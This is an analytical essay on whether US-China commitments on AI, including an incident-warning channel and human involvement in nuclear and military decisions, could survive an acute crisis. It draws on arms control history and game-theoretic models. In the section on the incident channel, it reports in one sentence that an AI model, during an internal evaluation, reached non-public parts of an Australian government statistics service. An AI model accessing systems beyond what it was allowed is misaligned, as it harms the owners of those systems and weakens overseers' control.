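# Whether AI Safety Agreements Between Rival States Can Survive a Military Crisis

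## The question, and the AI agreements it concerns

Since 2024, the United States and China have made a few commitments about artificial intelligence. Their governments have held talks on its risks, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and promised to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. None of these commitments is a treaty, and the two governments made all of them while they were at peace and talking to each other.

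The question is whether agreements of this kind would still work in an acute military crisis. In such a crisis, two states are fighting, or see a serious and near risk of fighting, and leaders must decide within hours or days. The agreements would be most useful then. If an AI system breaks into a foreign power grid, for example, a prompt warning from the country it came from could stop the victim from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. But a government that already expects an attack has more reason to disbelieve the warning, and the other country has more reason not to send it.

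### From Geneva to the September summit

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Afterwards, the two sides gave separate accounts and issued no joint statement. Neither government committed to anything, including a second meeting, and the delegations did not meet again while Biden was in office.

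Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments separately reported that the leaders had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement with no legal force, and nobody signed it. It does not define human control or provide for verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the other is keeping its word. It also does not cover AI in the early-warning systems that would inform a nuclear decision. Biden left office two months later, and no rule determines whether such a statement binds a successor.

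Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing, from 13 to 15 May 2026, revived the subject. The summit produced an intention to talk about AI. Chinese academics at Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments. Stanford University's DigiChina project, in its collection of specialists' reactions, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the newly announced channels "uncertain". According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue on 21 July. Asia Times expected two topics to lead the September summit: the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and the protection of intellectual property.

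China and the US held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted on 24 September in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in those pre-summit meetings. At that stage, Washington wanted an alert system limited to AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

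### The two September texts

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items. Each list covers AI in three sentences, and the two versions match closely. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both.

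| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
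| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Negotiators evidently worked from a common draft. The difference between "by" and "in" November is trivial, and the difference in the noun probably is too, though it could cause trouble. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to adopt his term. Beijing's published text uses "AI" throughout. Most reporters treat the two terms as synonyms, but researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. On that reading, the American version would not cover a fault in ordinary military software, such as the program that steers a drone, and a government could use this as a reason not to send an embarrassing alert.

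The two governments disagree more openly about where the talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said on 28 September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington through an intergovernmental AI dialogue (吴 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, Xinhua). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This disagreement need not prevent an incident channel, since two governments can warn each other of accidents without agreeing on who should regulate the technology, but it might make a broader restraint agreement more difficult.

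Support for the deal was also recent on both sides. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that earlier in 2026 Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and media had called similar warnings from an American AI company fearmongering meant to help the United States. Even at the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). He saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management, including a promised memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

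### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had set out American hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York nine days before the meeting. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

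The day after the meeting he announced something more specific. Trump and Xi, he told the broadcaster CNBC, had agreed that people must have a part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has his exact words, and he put the commitment in three different ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
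- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different promises. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover even a single drone choosing a target, and would forbid much of what armed forces are now developing. A rule about launching a "major military operation" would not cover that drone, or anything AI does once an operation is under way. The narrower reading is safer to assume, because Bessent returned to the word "major" when he explained the point. "Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" of 2024, since an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a machine's strike plan is involved in the decision.

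The only source for all of this is Bessent, a cabinet member describing his own president's achievements on television. His phrase "when it says that both sides agree" may refer to a written text, but he did not read one out, and the wording that Beijing accepted matters as much as his paraphrase. Until there is an agreed text to compare with his account, the November understanding is best treated as an oral commitment of uncertain scope.

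It is also unclear whether officials held the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, even if officials never met separately.

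### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is even less defined so far. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, which incidents a government would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert.

The only clue about staffing is who has been negotiating. Bessent runs the Treasury, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the first AI session. Economic officials can set up a channel, but they do not command forces or watch for attacks, and a warning sent in a crisis would have to reach people who do.

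The reporting threshold is harder. Bessent has spoken of swift notice of a "serious incident" involving a country's own models. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington probably would not have had to tell Beijing under the test the Americans first proposed, a threat to national security. It might have had to under the looser word "serious", although the victim was a third country. Reporting is also difficult in practice because the most advanced American models belong to private companies, and the government can warn Beijing only of what a company has noticed and passed on.

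The public statements also mention no duty for the recipient of an alert to reply, explain, or hold off from retaliating while engineers find out what happened. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Others have begun to propose remedies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, for instance, would start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

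### Why the chip dispute was not a military test

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The summit went ahead and, according to Bessent, produced the new understanding on military AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington to test the détente.

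China did not call off the AI talks in response to the chip controls, even though the talks had started inside the trade negotiations, where calling them off would have been easy. This is some evidence about linkage, the practice of making one agreement depend on behaviour in another dispute, so that suspending the agreement becomes a punishment or a bargaining tool. It does not prove that the AI agreements can withstand a shock.

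The chip dispute is very weak evidence about a military crisis. The chip controls put no soldiers or ships in danger, and no leader had to decide within hours whether an attack was coming. Both governments also had plenty to lose by walking out. They were still negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and they had another summit planned for December in Miami. When two states are close to war, trade matters less, a leader who talks to the enemy may look weak at home, and a message from the other side may be a trick. The dispute also gave neither government a reason to send an AI alert, so the channel would have gone untested even if it had been running.

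### Channels and restraint commitments

Many agreements between rivals are what diplomats call confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as notices, data exchanges or rules of conduct, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their arsenals. A treaty that caps missile numbers is not itself a confidence-building measure, although it may contain some. The US-China AI commitments all fit the description, since none of them limits what either country may build.

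The agreements differ in what they require of a government under pressure. The planned AI incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious event involving an AI system. It would fail if nobody sent a warning, nobody answered, or the recipient did not believe it. Keeping such a channel open takes little effort, even between enemies, and one honest message may be enough to justify that effort.

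A restraint commitment forbids an act. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding on military operations are both of this type. Such a commitment fails when one party does what it forbids, and the temptation to do so grows with the danger. A commander who believes that the enemy is letting machines decide in seconds will want to do the same. Violations are also hard to detect. Although a government can tell whether its call has gone through, it can hardly tell whether a human took part in the other side's decision to launch. The dialogue belongs to neither type, but officials could use it to work out the details of both.

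### Three tests of survival

Much of the disagreement about the historical record arises because people can mean different things when they say an agreement "survived" a war. It helps to ask separately whether the agreement was in force, whether the parties observed it, and whether they used it.

- An agreement is **in force** if it still binds the parties, because none of them has withdrawn from it or suspended it.
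- It is **observed** if the parties still do what it requires, such as sending a yearly list on the due date or keeping their aircraft away from a border.
- It is **used** if the parties turn to it when the crisis comes, for instance by sending the warning it provides for.

An agreement can stay in force without anyone acting, but it may go unused in a crisis because a government would have to decide to contact its enemy when doing so is especially difficult.

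Which test matters most depends on the type of agreement. For a channel, it is use, because a line that technicians test every morning is observed but is useless if no leader picks it up in an emergency. For a restraint commitment, observance matters most, though a government may also use the commitment by citing it in a warning to the other side. With the AI commitments, it is hard to judge even whether they remain in force. They have no treaty text and so no withdrawal clause, which means that about all one can check for the Lima statement is whether either government has disowned it.

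Most of the evidence on all three tests comes from South Asia and the Cold War, because the United States and China have not had an acute military crisis since they began making commitments about AI. India and Pakistan have fought while nuclear agreements between them were in force, most recently in May 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades in confrontation under agreements of their own, and historians can now trace in some detail how those agreements worked.

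## The case that narrow, useful agreements outlast crises

Rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other if each would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Scholars call such an agreement self-enforcing, because it needs no outside power to police it. Optimists argue that enemies will keep an agreement through a crisis, and even through fighting, if it benefits both sides and places little burden on them, and if specialists manage it out of public view. Two examples are the 1988 promise by India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

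Some agreements are more useful in a crisis than in calm, so governments have a reason to keep them and don't just neglect to cancel them. Two hostile navies can get past a collision in a quiet year, but the same collision might start a war when both fleets are on alert. A government that dropped its rules for avoiding collisions during such an alert would hurt itself, whatever it thought of the enemy. Optimists therefore expect governments to keep the agreements that stop their quarrel from escalating, even while the quarrel continues, much as states at war still exchange prisoners.

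### Six features to test

Optimists credit six features of an agreement. Each is a hypothesis, and the history of particular agreements could count against it.

| Feature | Why it should help in a crisis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: the agreement covers one kind of act or event | Few war aims require breaking it | A narrow agreement fails while a broad one between the same rivals holds |
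| Symmetry: both parties owe and receive the same things | Neither can hurt the other by suspending it without being hurt as much | One party suspends an even-handed agreement as a punishment |
| Fixed routine: duties fall due on set dates or in a set form | Officials can carry on without a new political decision | Officials stop a scheduled exchange once fighting starts |
| Low intelligence cost: compliance tells the enemy little of military use | A government can keep complying without helping the enemy to fight | Rivals stop a harmless exchange but continue a revealing one |
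| Professional custodians: officers or technical officials run it | They know its value and their opposite numbers | Leaders overrule the custodians or ignore them |
| Low political visibility: the public seldom hears of it | A leader wins no applause by suspending it | A famous agreement outlasts an obscure one |

These features tend to come together. Technical officials usually handle an agreement on one technical matter, and newspapers ignore it. If it survives, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. The most useful cases therefore have some of the features but not others, such as a famous agreement with a fixed routine, or an obscure one that benefits one party far more than the other. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, since it is easy to call an agreement "narrow" once it has survived.

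### Temptation and the weight of the future

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to work out when a self-enforcing agreement will hold. In each round, which might be a month or a year, two states each choose whether to keep the rule or break it. If both keep it, each gets R, the reward for cooperation. If both break it, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one breaks it, that state gets T, the highest payoff, and the other gets S, the lowest.

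If there were only one round, both would break the rule, because breaking pays more whatever the other side does. With many rounds, a breach now can cost a state the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose that retaliation is permanent, so that after one breach neither state ever keeps the rule again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. Keeping the rule for good is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it when

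d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If two states agree to keep combat aircraft away from their border, and T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the agreement holds if d is at least 2/4, or 0.5. In a crisis, a surprise move across the border is worth much more. If T rises to 9, the agreement holds only if d is at least 6/8, or 0.75. The same states might also send each other a list of certain facilities every year. Withholding the list gains a government very little, so if T is only 3.5 and R and P are unchanged, the exchange holds if d is at least 0.5/2.5, or 0.2.

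A crisis also lowers d, because a leader who expects war next week cares less about cooperation next year. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the value of keeping either agreement drops from 30 to 7.5, and the value of breaking it changes as follows.

| Agreement | T | d needed | Value of breaking it when d = 0.9 (keeping it: 30) | Value of breaking it when d = 0.6 (keeping it: 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
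| List exchange | 3.5 | 0.20 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Aircraft rule, in calm | 5 | 0.50 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Aircraft rule, in a crisis | 9 | 0.75 | 18.0 | 10.5 |

In the crisis the aircraft rule collapses, because breaking it is worth 10.5 and keeping it only 7.5. The rule would have survived either change alone, since it holds with T at 9 if d stays at 0.9, and with d at 0.6 if T stays at 5. A crisis is dangerous because it tends to raise T and lower d at the same time. The list exchange survives because, with d at 0.6, its T would have to pass 6 before breaking it was worth more than keeping it.

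The numbers are invented, and multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the thresholds. An agreement's survival depends on how the gain from a breach compares with the loss of cooperation afterwards, so low stakes alone do not make it safe. If the two states would hardly miss their list exchange, so that P is 2.9 instead of 1, the exchange needs a d of 0.83 and fails in the crisis despite the small temptation. The optimists' case therefore requires agreements to be useful as well as narrow.

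Under the same formula, an agreement that prevents accidents may hold in a crisis even though cheating has become more tempting, because losing the agreement would also do more harm. If losing the aircraft rule would now mean frequent clashes between nervous pilots, P might fall from 1 to −3. With T at 9, the rule would then need a d of only 6/12, or 0.5, and it would survive. The effect is weaker if both governments expect the crisis to be short, because P matters only in the rounds still to come.

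### What the model leaves out

The most obvious thing missing from the model is mistakes, since each state in it always knows what the other did. In a real crisis, a pilot may stray across a line or a radar operator may misread a screen, and under permanent retaliation one such error ends the agreement. If each round carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the agreement is more likely than not to be gone within 14 rounds. Governments can be more forgiving, but forgiveness weakens the deterrent. If they retaliate for only one round and then resume cooperation, the list exchange needs a d of 0.25, which is hardly more than before, but the aircraft rule in calm conditions needs a d of 1, which no government has. Another advantage of low temptation, then, is that the parties can overlook a mistake and still deter cheating.

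The model also leaves out fear. S, the payoff for keeping the rule when the other side breaks it, does not appear in the formula because the model assumes each state is sure the other will keep its word this time. *Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen 2005) identifies two separate threats to a peace that both sides want: the temptation to defect and the fear of being "played for the sucker". The invented numbers for the aircraft rule, with T at 5 and d at 0.6, show how much that fear matters. If S is 0, a government does better to keep the rule as long as it puts the chance that the enemy is about to break it below 50 percent. If S is −20, because a surprise attack would destroy the victim's air force on the ground, a 5 percent chance is enough to make breaking the rule first the better choice. A state that sends its list and gets none back loses almost nothing, at least if the list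 tells the enemy little, and this is the best argument for the optimists' interest in agreements that reveal little intelligence.

The model also leaves out domestic politics. It treats a state as one person with one set of payoffs, but d and T depend on who is in office. A leader facing an election may care little about the next decade, and may gain votes by publicly tearing up an agreement even if the country gains nothing. The model considers only one agreement at a time, so it cannot account for linkage, which can end an agreement that neither party wanted to cheat on.

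Finally, the model deals with whether states comply with an agreement, and hardly at all with whether they use it. A low T may keep an AI incident channel open without giving any official a reason to send a warning through it.

### Why some ceasefires last

The best-known statistical evidence that the content of agreements matters comes from ceasefires, some of which fail within days while others last indefinitely. India and Pakistan, for example, have repeatedly gone back to fighting, while North and South Korea have not, although they remain hostile. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna started from contrasts like this one in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), which measured how long peace lasted after interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997.

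She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace that has lasted so far will now fail, and how that risk varies with other facts about the case. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, even after she controlled for the decisiveness of the victory, the war's toll, the relative strength of the two sides and other factors. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna credits four measures in particular: demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by a third party, peacekeepers, and joint commissions where the former enemies settle disputes. She argues that these measures change what each side stands to gain from attacking, reduce uncertainty about the other's intentions, and help to manage accidents.

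Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) finds that strong ceasefire agreements went with a markedly lower risk of renewed war. The agreements may still have done nothing, if states sign strong ones when peace was going to last anyway. Controlling for the circumstances of each war answers part of this objection. The book also finds that states usually put more effort into an agreement where peace was hardest to keep. That should make strong agreements look worse in a simple comparison, just as a hospital that takes the sickest patients has a high death rate.

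This answer is good but incomplete. Two governments that badly want peace may write a strong agreement in a hard case and then keep the peace because they want it, and no list of controls fully captures how much they want it.

*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover the peace after every ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001 and, unlike Fortna, found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Whether a foreign power had replaced the loser's government did matter, though that effect faded with time if the new government was a puppet rather than a democracy. The two studies differ in more than sample size, since the later one includes both world wars and tests additional explanations. Even so, Fortna's result is too fragile to rely on heavily, because it disappeared when other researchers added a few decades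 of wars.

Even if Fortna is right, her findings give the optimists only limited support. She studied whether war resumed, not whether a particular agreement kept working once a crisis had begun. Most of the measures she found effective, such as peacekeepers and foreign guarantors, are also expensive and conspicuous. The joint commission comes closest to what the optimists describe, because it gives the same officials from both sides a regular place to sort out incidents. Her work supports the general claim that an agreement's design can matter between bitter enemies, but not the particular claim that a modest, low-profile design is best.

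### Forty-four attempts to restrain weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is a broader but less formal survey. It lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient India to the present. Judging each by whether it restrained what states did, Scharre and Lamberth find that 25 fully or mostly succeeded, six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and four had mixed or partial success. The other three come from ancient Hindu texts, and nobody knows whether armies obeyed them.

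The most important influence they find is military value, which is close to what the model calls T. States rarely give up a weapon that wins battles. The medieval popes' ban on the crossbow failed completely, while the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon have held, and few generals ever wanted weapons in either place. Other conditions also raise the odds:

- a simple rule with a clear line, such as "no gas"
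- a small number of parties
- some way for each party to see what the other is doing
- fear that the enemy will answer a breach in kind

They conclude that legal status has "little to no bearing" on an agreement's success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons for years even though they had no agreement. If they are right, the American and Chinese commitments on AI not being treaties matters less than one might think.

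The survey's wartime cases are the most relevant to a crisis, and they mostly support the reasoning behind the model. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared Britain would do the same to Germany. In a clear example of the error problem, German bombers then hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended. Germany used poison gas extensively during the war, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

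In light of this survey, the optimists' first feature, narrow scope, is better restated as the hypothesis that a ban lasts longer if it covers a small subject completely. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held partly because it is narrow and leaves armies free to use lasers that dazzle temporarily. But rules that allowed a weapon against some targets and forbade it against others did badly. Before the Second World War, states had agreed to limit which targets submarines and bombers could attack, but in wartime they attacked the forbidden targets too. Narrow wording can also leave a loophole. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas delivered by projectiles, so in the First World War Germany began by releasing gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth think, however, that complicated rules can work in peacetime between two parties, as they did in the American and Soviet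 missile treaties.

The survey suggests the opposite about political visibility. Sean Watts, whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth build on, argues that notoriety makes a weapon easier to regulate because campaigners and public disgust put pressure on governments. Rebecca Crootof, their other main source, thinks public opinion has some influence but is "far from decisive". Both sides may be right about different kinds of agreement. Publicity helps a ban on a hated weapon because breaking the ban brings shame. A yearly exchange of lists with an enemy lacks that protection, and publicity mainly gives its opponents something to attack.

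The survey is a limited test of the optimists' case. Its verdicts are two people's judgement, with no statistical comparison. Many of the successes concern weapons that states hardly wanted, so the agreements may have changed little. Almost all 44 were attempts to restrain the making, possession or use of weapons, so the survey is informative about restraint commitments but provides very little evidence about channels and routine notices, where the optimists are most confident.

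### The Uppsala agreements data

The newest comparative research comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. In April 2026 the centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students for two days to work on the data. One of the resulting studies, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the agreements by how strictly compliance is checked. The strictest give an independent body the right to inspect. Under weaker ones, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight.

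Wan and colleagues regard such agreements as fragile, with nothing to slow a collapse when trust breaks down. That is plausible, but their study measured how much oversight agreements have, not how long they last. The same figure could support a more optimistic view. If a party would gain almost nothing by breaking an agreement, the agreement may lack inspectors only because it didn't need them.

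By their count, states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. If an AI agreement needed inspections to survive a crisis, its prospects would be poor, because governments have almost stopped agreeing to them. An agreement that works without inspections is much easier to get.

*Trust but Quantify*, another study from the Alva Myrdal Centre, could help test the value of fixed routine. It scores verification in 31 agreements, partly by whether inspections happen automatically or only when one party requests them. That difference could matter a good deal in a crisis, because someone has to be willing to make the request. However, the study examines whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification, not which inspections continued under pressure. The centre's wider project, *AMC Data*, also gathers information on how states carry out their agreements,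 which is closer to the evidence needed to test whether agreements survive crises.

The centre's June analysis of the same 128 agreements bears on the largest gap in the repeated-game argument. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) concluded that good agreements matter but that "the binding constraint is domestic politics", meaning whether anyone at home is willing to make sacrifices to keep them. It advised watching changes of government, industry lobbying and the capacity of regulators instead of summit photographs. This clarifies the role of the optimists' professional custodians. An agreement needs people whose job is to keep it going and who have enough standing at home to be left alone when relations turn bad. The centre acknowledges that its data cannot show who will do that work. Only the histories of individual agreements can show whether an official still sent the yearly list while the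 two armies were fighting.

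## The case that crises break agreements or leave them idle

Even if an official did send the list while the armies were fighting, sceptics could still question how much that proved. They argue that rivals make agreements when they least need them, promise only what they would have done anyway, refuse the inspections that would make a serious promise credible, and suspend agreements to punish each other over other disputes. One can accept some of these arguments and reject others.

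### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control had never worked and never could. His reason, which he called the Arms Control Paradox, was that the more two nations want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their means of doing so. He suggested that in both the 1920s and the 1990s, arms control came after peace had already broken out.

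Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the idea to the present. The United States neither wants nor needs arms control with Britain or France. It might want arms control with Russia and China, but in his view those governments are arming to overturn an international order that Washington wants to preserve, and they won't bargain away the weapons they need to do so. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) adds that hostile authoritarian states typically violate limits once these become inconvenient, while Washington hesitates to object for fear of losing the agreement. If they are right, agreements depend on good relations, and the American and Chinese promises on AI, which were made during a thaw, will not last long once relations worsen.

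One reply is that enemies do reach agreements. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count alone doesn't refute Gray, since it includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states that got along fairly well. Her explanation of when rivals sign challenges him more. In her account, a state that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat signs nothing. If a political upheaval in the rival country lowers that figure towards 50 percent, the possible gains start to justify the risk, provided there is a lot of monitoring. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were studying how much scandal and election losses had weakened President Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.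 That December the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

This is a good answer to the claim that hostile states cannot agree, but it is less reassuring about a crisis, which usually pushes the estimate back up towards 90 percent. Vaynman's theory would then predict much the same outcome as Gray's.

Rivals may also sign agreements for competitive reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. Trachtenberg uses the same treaty as evidence for Gray, because the largest Soviet build-up of heavy offensive missiles came after it. Maurer and Trachtenberg could both be right, since a treaty that lasts because each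 party thinks it is gaining can still disappoint the party that expected more.

Gray's argument is also mainly about limits on weapons. Trachtenberg favours regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, and mentions existing US-Russian military contacts that the governments could revive, though he expects little from them. Two states willing to fight may still want to avoid fighting by accident, so the paradox threatens restraint commitments more than it threatens an AI incident channel. The sceptics also risk circular reasoning, as the optimists do with the word "narrow". If sceptics judge how hostile two states were by whether their agreement held, no case could ever count against them.

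### Promises that cost nothing

Even if an agreement holds, that might tell us very little, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly obey treaties without much enforcement and blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was high, but denied that this showed enforcement to be unimportant.

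They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make equally few errors, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

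The important measure of a treaty is therefore its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, Downs and colleagues find that the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

They find that many arms treaties required little of their signatories. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The next treaty, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. The great powers' Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s required much more, and it had the worst compliance problems. Two American aircraft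 carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

Of the four arguments, this one does the most damage to attempts to learn from agreements that lasted. It applies directly to the list exchange in the earlier model, which survived because there was little to gain by breaking it.

The best reply, I think, is that depth changes with circumstances.

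India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations restricts them very little in peacetime, when neither air force is bombing anything. Keeping it during an air war, when it rules out real targets, is better evidence that the agreement restrains them than decades of keeping it in peacetime. A sceptic can still say that neither side would have bombed a reactor anyway. To settle the point, historians would need evidence that one side was tempted, such as a target that planners proposed and then dropped because of the agreement.

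Downs and colleagues also describe a case in which a new design made states and companies obey a costly rule. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could check for the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new design worked partly because it made the rule easy to enforce, but two nuclear powers in a crisis have no equivalent of a port authority to enforce an agreement between them.

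The argument concerns treaties that require states to cut back on something, so it applies less to an agreement to share warnings. But the AI incident channel may demand more of states than it appears to, because a government using it would have to admit to a rival that it had lost control of one of its systems.

### Inspections that also find targets

Monitoring could in principle make far-reaching promises safe by exposing cheating before the cheater benefits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse it. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns where the gates, radars and permitted missiles are, which could help a rival attack the base.

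In their model, state B could secretly build weapons and state A wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. Let m be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability p, and d is again the weight on the next round. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and G is what B gains by becoming newly armed, compared with being caught and punished. The **transparency requirement** is that B must not find secret arming worthwhile:

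d[p + m(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − k

The left side is the reward B stands to lose multiplied by the chance that B loses it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The bigger the temptation, the higher m has to be.

The **security requirement** works in the other direction. Let W(m) be what A could expect from attacking, or from starting an arms race, with the knowledge that monitoring at level m has given it. Let E be what B could expect from shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If the states share a benefit worth 1 in each round, the deal is safe only when

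1 + dW(m) + E ≤ 1/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the total value of the deal to A and B. If what A expects to get from exploiting its knowledge and what B expects to get from expelling the inspectors add up to more than that, no division of the benefits will keep both in the deal. Since W rises with m, this condition sets a maximum level of monitoring, while the transparency requirement sets a minimum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

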